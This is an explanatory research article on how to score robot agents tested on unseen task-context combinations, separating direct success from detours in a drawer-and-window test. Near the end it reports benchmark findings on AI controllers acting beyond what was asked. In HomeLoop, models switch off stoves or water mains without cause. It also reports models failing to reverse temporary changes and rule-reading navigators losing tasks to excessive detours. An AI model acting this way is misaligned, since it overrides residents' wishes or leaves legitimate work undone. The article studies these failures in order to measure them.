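# Measuring whether an agent solves an unseen combination of task and context directly or by a familiar detour

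## Two ways to succeed on an unseen combination

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of things already met separately. Researchers who train robots and other software agents test for it by leaving one combination out of the training data and then giving the agent that combination. The usual score is the share of attempts that reach the goal. In some tests this score is ambiguous, because the agent can reach the goal without facing the omitted combination.

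Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated robot arm that can reach a drawer, a window, a cube and two buttons. One button locks and unlocks the drawer, and the other does the same for the window. They removed from the training data every instance of the arm opening the drawer directly while the window was closed and unlocked. They kept drawer openings with the window in other positions and other activity with the window closed and unlocked. Then they started the arm with the drawer and window both closed and unlocked, and set the goal as the same scene with the drawer open.

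The arm can pull the drawer open. It can also press a button to lock the window, open the drawer, and press the button again to unlock the window. Kim and colleagues describe a variant in which the arm opens the window, opens the drawer, and then closes the window. The training data contain each step of the two longer routes. All three routes end with the drawer open and the window closed and unlocked.

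A check of the final state cannot distinguish a direct solution from a familiar detour. The scene comes from *OGBench*, a public benchmark by Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), whose success test for such tasks checks only the objects, not the position of the arm. A run stops as soon as the agent reaches the goal, and it counts as one success whether the agent pulled the drawer once or performed a sequence of three manipulations.

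### How the agent learns

The arm's controller is a goal-conditioned agent, which receives a goal along with its observation and chooses actions to reach that goal. Its policy π(a | s, g) gives the probability of each action a in state s when the goal is g. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the arm, the cube, the drawer, the window and both locks.

In the setting that Park and colleagues call offline, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out during training. The dataset consists of trajectories, which are sequences of alternating states and actions. For the drawer scene, it holds a million steps from a thousand episodes in which scripted controllers handled the objects at random. The trajectories have no rewards and no labels such as "opening the drawer". If a pairing is missing from the dataset, the agent cannot practise it before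 the test.

The aim of training is to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. Park and colleagues write this as maximising the expected sum of γᵗ·δ(sₜ, g) over the steps t of a run, where δ marks arrival at the goal g and γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later arrivals count for less. The pull is therefore a better route than locking and unlocking the window on the way, because it takes fewer steps. An agent that takes the longer route misses the best solution, but its run still counts fully towards the success rate.

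The goal in this setting is a full state, which specifies the window and its lock as well as the drawer. An arm that takes the longer route must therefore undo any changes it made to the window or lock. If the goal were only "drawer open", the arm could lock the window and leave it locked.

### Task and context

The task is the change the agent must bring about, here from a closed drawer to an open one. The context is the parts of the situation that need not change for the task, here the closed and unlocked window. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction, calling components "task-endogenous" if they must change to accomplish the task and "task-exogenous" if they need not change when the agent does the task in the best way.

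Whether an object belongs to the task or the context depends on the goal. In the drawer test, the window is part of the context. In another of the tests, the window is open, the drawer is closed and locked, and the goal is to close the window, so the window is part of the task and the drawer is part of the context.

Context can also matter to the task even though it need not change. In a third test, the arm has to put the cube into a drawer that is already open. The open drawer is context because it can stay as it is, but the arm could not do the task without it.

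Kim and colleagues base the split on the assumption that the next condition of the task's components depends only on their present condition and the action, not on the context. This is plausible for the drawer, because a pull that opens it beside an open window should also open it beside a closed one. They concede that the assumption may fail in realistic environments. For example, if an open window blocked the arm's path to the handle, a pull learned with the window closed would no longer work.

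*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "context" differently. It describes a framework in which the context is a seed, an identifier or a list of parameters that determines which level or task the agent gets. A video game player cannot change the seed, whereas the longer route here depends on the arm being able to reach the window.

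### The empty cell

A small grid, simplified from the drawer scene, shows what the agent has and has not met.

| Context | Open the drawer | Close the drawer | Move the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window closed and unlocked | never seen | seen | seen |
| Window closed and locked | seen | seen | seen |
| Window open and unlocked | seen | seen | seen |

The data include the context in the first row and the task in the first column, but the cell where they meet is empty. An agent that pulls the drawer open at once acts in that empty cell. An agent can also lock the window, which moves it to the second row, open the drawer there, and then unlock the window to return to the first row. This detour works only if the data also cover locking the window while the drawer is closed and unlocking it while the drawer is open.

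The formal definition rests on the idea of support, the set of values to which a distribution gives a probability above zero. Write p(c, t) for the probability that context c and task t occur together in the training data. The pair (c\*, t\*) is an unseen combination if

- p(c\*, t) > 0 for at least one task t,
- p(c, t\*) > 0 for at least one context c,
- p(c\*, t\*) = 0.

In an unseen combination, each part appears in the training data, but the two never appear together. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) call this "out-of-combination" in *Learning to Extrapolate*, where they define it for whole distributions of test inputs rather than single pairs. Kim and colleagues adopt the definition, with the agent's current state as one part and the change it must make as the other. Because positions in the simulator are continuous and hardly ever repeat exactly, they describe each context in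 their tests by simple conditions such as "window closed".

The definition excludes two similar cases. If the training data showed the arm opening the drawer beside a closed, unlocked window a few times, the pairing would be rare, and the test would measure how well the agent copes with a change in frequencies. If the test used a kind of drawer that appears nowhere in the data, one of the parts would be new. A failure can be attributed to the combination only when both parts are familiar and the pair is absent, and even then other causes need to be ruled out.

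Knowing an empty cell's row and column is not enough to fill it in. Netanyahu and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, an unseen combination can be as hard as an input unlike anything in training. They prove that a learner's error stays bounded under certain conditions, the main one being a "low-rank" structure. In the simplest case, each entry of a table is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. If the first row reads 2, 4 and the second row reads 3 and a blank, the blank must be 6. Without such a rule, it could be anything. The assumption that the window does not affect the drawer's movement plays a similar role, because it gives the agent a reason to expect the known pull to succeed in the new context.

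### Direct success, detour success and their rates

Direct success means reaching the goal by doing the held-out task in the held-out context. In the drawer test, the agent opens the drawer while the window stays closed and unlocked. Detour success means reaching the same goal through a sequence of steps that are each in-distribution (present in the training data).

Both kinds of success reuse what the agent already knows, and the field's general terms do not distinguish them. Kirk and colleagues list "systematicity", which means recombining known parts and rules, as one form of compositional generalisation. Their example is an agent that has mastered the basics of stacking blocks and then builds new configurations. A direct run combines a known task with a known context, while a detour strings known steps together. Ordering those steps may take real skill, but a detour provides no evidence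 that the agent can open the drawer in the context from which the researchers removed that task.

The plain success rate is the share of all test runs that reach the goal by any route, and the direct success rate is the share that end in direct success. Both rates are out of the same total, including failed runs, so the direct rate cannot exceed the plain rate, but it can be much lower. One agent that Kim and colleagues tested on the drawer reached the goal in 99% of runs but did so directly in 29%.

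### Earlier tests and the 2026 paper

Researchers tested agents on unseen pairings before they began counting direct successes separately. *Synthesized Policies for Transfer and Adaptation across Tasks and Environments* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) arranges tasks and environments in a grid and distinguishes three settings. In the first, the agent has encountered both the task and the environment, but never together. In the second, either the task or the environment is new, and in the third, both are. In the last two settings, the agent gets a little new training data, such as a single demonstration.

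Their main experiment used twenty mazes and twenty tasks, each of which was to collect two coloured treasures in a given order. They trained the agent on 144 of the 400 maze-task pairs, chosen so that every maze and every task appeared at least once, and tested it on the other 256. A run counted as a success if the agent finished within 300 steps. Their method, which builds a policy from one learned code for the maze and another for the task, succeeded in 83.3% of runs on trained pairs and 82.1% on unseen ones. A version that ignored differences between mazes dropped from 64.1% on trained pairs to 41.5% on unseen ones, so testing on unseen pairs revealed a weakness that was only partly visible on trained pairs. New mazes or tasks were much harder than new pairings of known ones. In the second setting, the full method succeeded in 50.5% of runs on known tasks in new mazes and 21.5% on new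 tasks in known mazes.

Hu and colleagues reported only success, which was reasonable for their mazes. A detour like the one in the drawer example requires a context that the agent can change and then restore. An agent can wander through a maze, but it cannot rebuild the walls into a layout it knows better, collect the treasures there and restore the old layout. In the simulated rooms of their second experiment, the agent could open things and carry objects, but it could not swap one room for another.

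Success alone is still a common measure. *OpenRUA* (2026) presents a system that writes and revises robot control programs while the robot works. The paper reports success rates on a benchmark with 16 composite household tasks whose templates are absent from the benchmark's pretraining data. Unlike the drawer test, which holds out one pairing of task and context, these tests hold out whole task templates.

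Kim and colleagues report the direct success rate alongside the plain one to check whether their agent acted in contexts that were new for the task. They argue that the plain rate can overstate this ability. They held out three pairings in the drawer scene and five in a puzzle with a four-by-four grid of buttons, where pressing a button switches its colour and those of the buttons next to it.

The puzzle permits detours of the same kind. A second press of a button undoes the first, and the order of presses does not affect the final colours. The agent can therefore press another button, then the target, then the other button again, and reach the same pattern as by pressing the target alone. The puzzle is a less clear example of an unseen combination of task and context than the drawer scene, where the window can stay exactly as it was. Kim and colleagues list the colours of the target button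 and its neighbours as context, but pressing the target switches all of them. By the definition above, these colours belong to the task, since they must change. The held-out case is better described as a press from a particular starting pattern.

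## Why agents take the familiar route

An agent trained to reach its goal in as few steps as possible should pull the drawer open immediately, but several features of offline training can lead it to lock the window first. More than one of these features can affect the same agent, and different features can cause the same detour.

### Misjudging the direct route

Many goal-conditioned agents learn a value function V(s, g), which estimates how good state s is as a starting point for reaching goal g. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor γ, a goal d steps away has the value γᵈ. Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Suppose the direct pull takes 20 steps and the detour, with its three manipulations, takes 60.

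| Route | Steps | True value | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer | 20 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Lock the window, open the drawer, unlock the window | 60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With correct values, the agent pulls the drawer. With the estimates in the last column, it locks the window, because a value of 0.40 corresponds to a route of about 91 steps. Any estimate for the direct route below 0.55, a third less than the true value, makes the detour look better. If the detour added only 10 steps instead of 40, an underestimate of about 10% would be enough.

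Such errors can arise from how the agent learns values. For each recorded step from a state s to the next state s′, training moves V(s, g) towards γ·V(s′, g). Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the goal along the recorded steps. Kim and colleagues penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the learned values lean towards the better recorded outcomes. But no recorded step opens the drawer while the window is closed and unlocked, so value cannot spread back through that step, and the network has to extrapolate from other situations.

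The remaining data could even make the pull look harmful. They include half-open drawers in this context because the arm still closes the drawer there, so the recorded steps that follow lead to a closed drawer. If closing it takes another 10 steps and the detour then takes 60, the best recorded route from the half-open drawer takes 70 steps and has a value of 0.49, compared with 0.55 for the closed drawer. An agent that learned exactly these values would rate the first half of the pull as a move away from the goal. Drawer openings beside an open or locked window raise the pull's estimated value, because the same network also learns from them.

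Kim and colleagues infer that the methods they compared assign higher value to detours, because those methods had low direct success rates. They do not report the value estimates, and an agent with correct values could behave the same way if its policy had never learned to pull the drawer in that state.

### Copying recorded actions

A policy could simply choose the action with the highest estimated value. In offline training this is risky, because the estimates are least reliable for actions that the data do not contain. Many methods use weighted imitation instead. They train the policy to copy recorded actions, and to copy an action more strongly if it led to a better state. For a recorded action a that took the agent from s to s′, the training objective is to maximise

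exp(β·A) · log π(a | s, g), where A = V(s′, g) − V(s, g).

A is the advantage, which is positive if the step improved the agent's position. The constant β, which Kim and colleagues set to 3, controls how quickly the weight grows with the advantage. In practice, they use a reward of −1 for every step before arrival, which makes the values negative but keeps their order. The 20-step route has a value of about −18 and the 60-step route about −45. With these rewards, an action that shortens the remaining route from 60 steps to 59 has a weight of 5.2, while one that lengthens it to 61 has a weight of 0.19.

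These weights apply only to actions in the dataset. In the drawer test's starting state, the data include the arm pressing the button that locks the window but never pulling the drawer open. (Each of these actions is a sequence of small arm movements.) Training can therefore raise the probability of pressing the button in that state, but no term in the objective raises the probability of pulling the drawer open. A perfect value function would not change this, because it can only reweight existing examples.

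The agent may still learn to pull the drawer beside a closed window through generalisation. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so learning to pull the drawer beside an open window also changes what it does beside a closed one. Whether this change is large enough, and in the right direction, to produce the pull depends on the network.

Some methods also choose between actions at test time. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) describes a policy that learns by imitation and then filters its own sampled actions, keeping those that suit a promising subgoal. This improves the choice among the sampled actions, but the filter cannot select the pull if the policy never samples it.

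### Turning a detour into a training example

The drawer dataset contains no goals, so the training procedure supplies them by hindsight relabelling, which treats a state reached later in a recorded trajectory as if it had been the goal. Kim and colleagues choose every goal for training their policies this way. For the value function, they take half the goals from later in the same trajectory, 30% from random states in the dataset, and 20% from the current state.

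Suppose the scripted controllers happened to lock the window, open the drawer and unlock the window during one episode. Relabelling turns the last state into a goal, even though nobody planned it as one. This produces an example with the same start and goal as the drawer test, apart from small differences in position. The example trains the agent to begin by moving towards the window's button.

Removing every direct opening from the data would leave this example in, because the drawer opened while the window was locked. The agent would then have trained on a detour from this start to this goal, even though the held-out task and context never occur together. It could reach the goal by that detour without generalising to a new pairing of task and context or of start and goal.

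### Joining familiar segments

An agent can also take a detour that no single training trajectory contains by stitching, which means joining pieces of different trajectories. For example, one trajectory might lock the window while the drawer is closed, another might open the drawer while the window is locked, and a third might unlock the window while the drawer is open. Each piece takes 20 steps. Working backwards from the goal, value learning assigns 0.82 to the state before unlocking, 0.67 to the state before opening the drawer, and 0.55 to the state before locking. The agent can follow these rising values from one piece to the next. The pieces don't have to meet at exactly the same arm position, as long as the network assigns similar values to similar states.

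*QHyer* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated maze whose training segments come from different regions. Implicit Q-learning, which spreads value backwards through the data, joined the segments and reached the goal. A Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from recent history and a desired outcome, did not.

An earlier paper, *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024), defined stitching as generalisation to unseen combinations of state and goal, where both occur in the data but never in the same trajectory. In its smallest example, one data-collecting policy travels from state 2 to state 5 and another from state 1 to state 4, and their paths cross at state 3. No trajectory leads from 2 to 4, however long the two policies collect data. Value learning can still work back from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2. Imitation with relabelled goals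 never trains on the pair (2, 4), so it isn't guaranteed to choose the right action there.

Ghugare and colleagues then tested imitation methods in mazes. They found that most of the test pairs in a popular collection of maze datasets already appeared in its training data, so they collected new data in which each policy kept largely to its own region. A Decision Transformer and a simpler imitation method, RvS, struggled to travel between regions. Training the Decision Transformer on ten times as much data helped little, and adding layers made no difference. It worked better to change the relabelling by replacing some goals with states from later in a different trajectory that passed near the original goal, which improved RvS on five of six tasks.

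In these mazes, the unseen combination is a pairing of start and goal, so a stitched route between them counts as success. The drawer test instead uses an unseen pairing of task and context, and the equivalent stitched route is a detour. A method that stitches better may therefore raise the plain success rate without raising the direct success rate.

The same applies to a remedy from Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*. They train a policy to give similar codes to states that follow one another in the data. Given a distant goal, the policy then acts much as it would if given a waypoint on the way there. This helps an agent whose training covers the route to the waypoint. In the drawer scene, however, "window locked, drawer closed" is one of the waypoints that the data connect to the goal, so these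 representations could encourage the detour.

### Stitching without value backups

Researchers have often credited stitching to temporal-difference learning, in which the estimate for one state builds on the estimate for the next. Monte Carlo learning instead fits each estimate to what happened in the rest of the episode. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues compared the two in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (October 2025), using a grid world where an agent picks up boxes and puts them on target squares. The agents collected their own data, 500 million steps per training run, and most of the results combine five runs with different random seeds.

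One test used a six-by-six board divided into quarters. During training, the agent had to move all the boxes from one quarter to an adjacent one. At test time, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do with two familiar transfers. A temporal-difference method called DQN succeeded almost every time with one box, but its success rate fell with more boxes, reaching 0% with four. Two Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test than in training even with one box.

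Many of DQN's failures with several boxes came from leaving the familiar route. To stay within its training experience, the agent has to gather all the boxes in an adjacent quarter before moving any of them on. If it carries one box towards the final quarter before the others are gathered, it creates an arrangement that never occurred in training, and its value estimates for that arrangement may be poor. Bortkiewicz and colleagues inspected the runs and found more failures of this kind as the number of boxes grew. A familiar route can therefore be safer for an agent that generalises badly, even when a shorter route exists.

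Another test used a five-by-five board, with every individual state within the agent's training experience. The agent trained on episodes in which one of three boxes already stood on its target, then had to move all three in the test. Most methods of both kinds did nearly as well in the test as in training. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, whose weak performance Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute mainly to poor exploration. In a version with four boxes, a Monte Carlo method called contrastive reinforcement learning still performed well after training in which it had to move only three.

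Larger networks reduced the difference between training and test performance for both temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning. The small network had two layers of 256 units, and the large one had two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each. This increase in size had a greater effect than the choice of learning method.

In the drawer test, an agent may therefore stitch a detour together even if its training method has no explicit mechanism for stitching. The grid experiments do not show whether a larger network would also make the direct pull more likely, because they count success by any route. They also use discrete moves and fresh data, so the sizes of these effects may differ for an arm that learns from a fixed dataset.

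### Proposing familiar subgoals

In some agents, a high-level policy proposes a subgoal a short way ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. In the drawer scene, Kim and colleagues place the subgoal 10 steps ahead. They train the high-level policy by weighted imitation too, but it copies recorded subgoals instead of actions.

This suggests that detours can also come from the high-level policy. When the drawer is closed and the window beside it is closed but unlocked, the recorded futures include a locked window but never show the drawer being opened directly. The high-level policy may therefore propose locking the window, and the low-level policy may do so correctly. The agent would then take the detour even if its low-level policy could have opened the drawer when given that goal.

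This explanation is a hypothesis. Kim and colleagues do not report which subgoals their agents proposed in the drawer test. Their method also has two levels, yet it took the direct route more often than the methods they compared it with, so a high-level policy alone does not force detours. On eight standard manipulation tasks, their two-level method averaged 56.3% success, against 29.5% for a one-level agent with similar components. The one-level agent did better at moving a single cube, with 96% success against 86%.

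### Representing a task by the change it needs

To open the drawer directly, the agent has to treat pulling it as the same task whether the window is open or closed. Kim and colleagues try to achieve this by describing the task as a change from the start to the goal, with the window left out of the description. They call this description an analogy.

They build it from distances. Let d(x, y) be the smallest number of steps needed to get from state x to state y. For a start s, a goal g and any other state x, the analogy is

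α(s, g)(x) = d(x, g) − d(x, s).

It compares how far x is from the goal with how far x is from the start. Suppose opening or closing the drawer takes 20 steps and stopping halfway takes 10. For the task of opening the drawer, the analogy has these values:

| Drawer in state x | Steps to "open" | Steps to "closed" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Half-open | 10 | 10 | 0 |
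| Open | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Suppose the window in state x is in the wrong position and takes 15 steps to fix. Both distances rise by 15, so their difference stays the same. The last column therefore describes opening the drawer whether the window is open or closed, as long as the steps for the window and the drawer can be added together. A single distance would describe the task less well, since opening the drawer and closing the window could both take 20 steps.

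Kim and colleagues prove a more general result. They measure distance only in the parts of the scene that the task must change, and they assume that those parts evolve independently of the context. Under these and some technical assumptions, the analogy depends only on the required change, and an agent can choose the best action from the current state and the analogy alone.

An agent cannot store a separate difference for every state. Kim and colleagues therefore train two networks, φ and ψ, so that the inner product φ(x)·ψ(g) stands in for the distance from x to g. The analogy then becomes φ(x)·(ψ(g) − ψ(s)). Since x appears only in the first factor, the vector ψ(g) − ψ(s) can represent the change by itself. In their experiments, this vector has 256 numbers, which another network compresses to 32.

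The theory does not guarantee that this learned vector ignores the window. To check this, Kim and colleagues calculated the vector for 20,000 pairs of start and goal and looked at examples of pairs with similar vectors. Two such pairs both involved closing the drawer, although the windows or buttons differed. This supports the idea, but a few examples do not show how often the context still affects the vector.

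A similar representation has helped agents that collect their own data. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) gave a policy the direction and distance to its goal in a learned space instead of the goal's raw coordinates. Their full method, which also selects intermediate targets during training, had a higher final success rate than the raw-coordinate method on seven of nine tasks. On one cylinder-pushing task, changing only the policy's input raised success from 4.4% to 74.2%. A larger network with raw coordinates reached only 4.7%, so extra capacity does not explain the improvement. Swaminathan and colleagues did not hold out pairings of task and context, so their results show that a relative goal can be easier to learn from, but not that the learned change will work in a new context.

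### Combining the change with a new context

Recognising the change is only part of the problem, because the agent still has to fill the empty cell where that change meets the test context. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the way a network can combine the state and the analogy. They write the value function as

V(s, g) = Ω₁(s) · Ω₂(α(s, g)),

where one network processes the state, another processes the change, and the two results meet only in an inner product. This form is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two results when the other stays fixed. The policies have the same structure. The network for the change can learn from drawer openings beside open or locked windows, while the network for the state can learn from everything else the arm does beside a closed, unlocked window.

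The small table of 2, 4, 3 and a blank shows why this can help:

| Context | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar context | 2 | 4 |
| Test context | 3 | ? |

If each entry is the product of a row number and a column number, the table has rank one and the blank must be 6. The row numbers could be 1 and 1.5, for example, and the column numbers 2 and 4. If each entry is instead the sum of a row number and a column number, the blank must be 5. If the table has rank two, the blank can be any number except 6.

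Discounted values can fit a rank-one table. If the window has no effect on the drawer, the value of opening the drawer is the same in every row. If a context adds a fixed number of steps to every task, it multiplies all the values in its row by the same factor. But if a closed window blocked the drawer's handle, it would lower the value of opening the drawer without changing the other values. A rank-one table fitted to the remaining entries would then predict the wrong value for the missing one.

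Netanyahu and colleagues, who introduced this approach, state three conditions under which it works:

- The training data cover the rest of the table: familiar contexts with familiar changes, the test context with other changes, and the test change in other contexts.
- The correct answers really have the bilinear form, with no more factors than the learner allows for, and their size never exceeds a limit M.
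- The familiar part of the table varies enough to identify those factors. If the first row read 0 and 0, for example, it would give no information about how the two columns compare, and the blank could be anything.

Under these conditions, if the mean squared error in training is at most σ²/4κ, the error on unseen pairings is at most κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) times the training error. Here κ is larger when the data cover the table less evenly, and σ² measures the variety in the familiar part. With κ = 3, M = 1 and σ = 1, the test error could be up to 585 times the training error, so the bound is informative only when the agent fits its training data very closely.

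Kim and colleagues argue that their setting plausibly meets these conditions. However, the theorem does not fully cover their implementation, which passes several inner products through another small network, so the final output need not be bilinear. They also train with losses other than the squared error used in the theorem. The support for their method is therefore mainly experimental.

In those experiments, representing the change did little on its own to raise success. A two-level agent that used the analogies without the bilinear structure averaged 39.6% success on the eight standard manipulation tasks, about the same as a similar agent with a different representation of the goal (39.3%). The agent with both analogies and bilinear structure reached 56.3%. These success rates do not show which routes the agents took. The advantage also depended on the input. When the agents received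 camera images instead of full states, the bilinear agent averaged 31.2% on five tasks, while an older two-level method without analogies averaged 62.0%.

### What "prefers the detour" can mean

Kim and colleagues write that the methods they compared often "prefer" familiar routes. An agent that locks the window in most runs may do so for different reasons, and the word "prefer" doesn't distinguish between them.

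The agent may take the familiar route because it cannot take the direct one. For example, its policy may never produce a pull beside a closed, unlocked window. Weighted imitation can lead to such a policy, and correcting the value function would not necessarily help. The agent needs some way to carry the action over from other contexts.

Alternatively, the agent may be able to pull the drawer but misjudge the result, valuing the direct route at 0.40 instead of 0.82. Here "prefers" is accurate, because the agent ranks one available route above another. A better estimate would change its behaviour.

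An agent may also reach the goal by accident. Ghugare and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer ten times in a world of five states and tested it on an unseen pairing of start and goal. The three models that succeeded had learned to go up from the starting state, whatever the goal was. The other seven had learned to go right whenever they received that goal, whatever state they were in. When Ghugare and colleagues changed the data so that the correct action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten models failed. In a slightly larger world, the same kind of change reduced successes from ten out of ten to none.

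An arm could succeed by a similar habit, locking the window, opening the drawer and unlocking the window because that sequence was common in its data. It would then do the same even if the goal were to leave the drawer closed. A direct success can also be accidental, if the arm pulls any drawer handle within reach. Tests that change the goal or examine the agent's value estimates are needed to distinguish these cases from deliberate ones, because counting the routes cannot.

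## Choosing which kind of success to count

Before testing an agent on an unseen combination, an evaluator has to decide what they want to learn. A household buying a robot wants to know whether it will open the drawer, so it needs the plain success rate. A researcher studying generalisation needs the direct success rate, to find out whether the agent can open the drawer in a context where the training data never showed it being opened. A warehouse manager who pays for every minute also wants to know how long the robot takes, which requires a measure of time or path length.

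Directness is different from efficiency, though the drawer test makes them easy to confuse because the direct route is also the shortest. Kim and colleagues justify leaving detours out of the direct success rate on the grounds that a detour takes longer than the pull. But an arm that loses its grip three times while pulling the drawer is still direct, even though it is slow. An agent can also waste steps without avoiding anything unfamiliar. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a web agent that had to add two products to a shopping cart and then remove one. It succeeded in 13 actions instead of the reference solution's 9, partly because it searched for both product names as one garbled string.

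An agent can also achieve plain success while being extremely slow. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a test on a real robot arm in which AI coding agents took about 30 minutes for each task that a person completes in 20 seconds. Distance is a poor measure of effort for an arm that stays in one place, but an evaluator can count actions instead. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) adapts SPL, which gives less credit for longer paths, to compare the number of skills a robot attempts with the number in a human's run.

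### The case for counting detours

The simplest argument for counting a detour as a success is that the agent did what the user asked. The goal specified a state of the drawer and the window, and the detour produced it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends scoring the final state against the user's intent rather than the literal instruction, and a user who wants a drawer open may not care how the robot gets it open.

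Detours can also take skill, since combining familiar steps is a form of generalisation. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can plan with familiar skills may learn more from a detour than from a direct solution.

A detour may also be the sensible choice for an agent that is unsure of the direct action. Suppose again that the pull takes 20 steps and the detour 60, with a discount factor of 0.99, and that the detour always works but a failed pull ends the run. If the pull works with probability p, it is worth 0.82p, while the detour is worth 0.55, so the detour is better whenever p is below about 0.67. The threshold is lower if a failed pull wastes only a few seconds, and higher if it might break the handle. This argument applies to an agent that weighs its own uncertainty. Kim and colleagues' method has no separate estimate of confidence in an action, so its detours are not evidence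 of caution.

The shortest route is sometimes harmful. In a grid world from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, so the fastest agent collides with it. Most of the simulated household tasks in *OopsieVerse* (2026) have an easy strategy that reaches the goal but risks damage, and a safer one that takes more care. In *CORNAV* (2026), a navigation system for construction sites usually chose longer routes on one floor to avoid active work zones. A rule that penalized every detour would lower that system's score for avoiding those zones.

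### What a detour leaves unproved

In the drawer-opening test, the agent that used analogies without the bilinear structure reached the goal in 99% of runs but did so directly in only 29%. The full method of Kim and colleagues had a similar plain rate, 98%, but a direct rate of 57%. A one-level agent, GCIQL with a learned goal representation, reached the goal in only 81% of runs but opened the drawer directly in 53%. It therefore ranks below the first agent on plain success but above it on direct success. Each figure is an average over four training runs, and the direct rates varied widely between training runs (with standard deviations of 12 to 17 percentage points), so the exact gaps are uncertain. Even so, a high plain rate is not enough to claim that an agent has the withheld skill. An agent with a low direct rate may also have the skill, since it may be able to pull the drawer but still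 choose the detour.

Detours also depend on equipment that the direct route does not need. The agent can lock the window only if the button works and is within reach, and nobody is using the window. An agent that relies on the detour will fail in a home where the button is broken or missing, and the owner cannot foresee this from its plain success rate in the simulator.

### Temporary side effects

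A detour changes things the user did not ask the robot to change. Locking a window for half a minute is harmless in most homes. But if the arm opens the window and then closes it, the cat may get out in between, and closing the window does not undo that.

A check of the final state can miss an unsafe step along the way. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to put an apple on a stained plate. If the robot puts the apple down and only then wipes the plate, the final state looks safe. *IS-Bench* therefore checks safety conditions before or after specific risky steps. In its simulated household tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.8%, but 42.5% safely, so the two scores rank the models in opposite order.

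Some measures of side effects have the same gap. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) compares the environment at the end of an episode with the state it would have reached without the agent's interference. This measures lasting damage but not changes that the agent fully undid. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) discusses discouraging irreversible actions, which would allow the agent to lock the window if it could unlock it again.

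*CRAFT* (2026), a paper on route planning, distinguishes "step" constraints, which must hold at every point of a route (such as keeping the battery above zero), from "trip" constraints, which must hold only at the destination (such as having visited every required stop). The detour satisfies the trip constraint that the window is unlocked at the end, but breaks the step constraint that it stays unlocked throughout. The evaluator has to decide which of these the user would want.

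Outside the test, the robot may also omit the last step, because a person who says "open the drawer" does not ask it to restore the window. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) examined how ten models handled requests that implied a temporary change, such as reducing motion on a screen for a video-editing session. In 64% of cases, the models made no plan to reverse the change. Those requests concerned software settings, so the figure may not carry over to robots. But they hinted at when the change should end, while a request to open a drawer gives no hint about the window.

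Unrequested changes cause many failures in simulated homes. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models as controllers of a household robot with access to networked devices. Among failed runs, those with a prohibited intervention outnumbered those with a missed intervention by more than two to one. Three of the models switched off the stove or the water main before taking any images, even when the alarm had a harmless cause. A resident can turn the stove back on, but the robot has still interrupted the meal. The benchmark therefore checks both the actions and the outcome, and penalizes every action.

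The direct success rate excludes only some runs with side effects. In the drawer test, it excludes runs in which the arm locks or opens the window, but it could still include a run in which the arm knocks over a vase while pulling the drawer. *RoboPRO* (2026) measures such damage separately, using the force between the arm and its surroundings and changes to objects other than the target.

### Arrival and compliance in navigation

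Recent navigation research clearly shows that scoring only the final state can be insufficient. *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that guide a simulated robot between buildings. In the outdoor task, a run succeeds when the robot comes within three metres of its goal. The paper separately measures how much of the outdoor distance lies in permitted areas, such as pavements and crossings, rather than in vehicle lanes and planted areas. This measure includes failed runs.

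SocialNav and a system that combined a supervising agent with a navigation policy called OmniNav-fast both arrived in 74% of runs. Their SPL scores, which also account for path length, were close, at 70.2% and 69.3%. But SocialNav covered 79.4% of its outdoor distance in permitted areas, compared with 55.4% for the other system, a difference that neither arrival rate nor SPL measures.

Success also rose while efficiency fell in these tests. When the robot had to find an object indoors, adding the supervising agent to another policy raised success from 38% to 40.5%. But the average distance travelled, including failed runs, more than doubled from 21 to 46 metres, and SPL fell from 35.7% to 32.3%.

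The direct route is not always the better one. *Rule-VLN* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added traffic signs such as "No Entry" to a street-navigation test, so an agent often has to go round to obey them. At the easiest level, an agent called FLAME completed 24.36% of its tasks both with and without a module that reads the signs. The module cut the ratio of violations to steps near a rule from 21.17% to 12.47%. It also lowered SPL from 18.8% to 17.7%, so a buyer who looked only at SPL would have chosen the version that broke more rules.

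Caution can also reduce task completion. At the hardest level, Wen and colleagues tried different vision-language models inside the module. With LLaVA, the agent broke fewer rules than with Qwen (21.2% against 23.7%) but completed fewer tasks (7.7% against 9.9%), which they attribute to excessive detours. *Map2Route* (2026), another navigation benchmark, reports several route preferences separately because they have different scales and directions. Success, directness and side effects are also better reported separately, because a single combined number would hide the trade-off between them.

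### A household robot and a sticking lock

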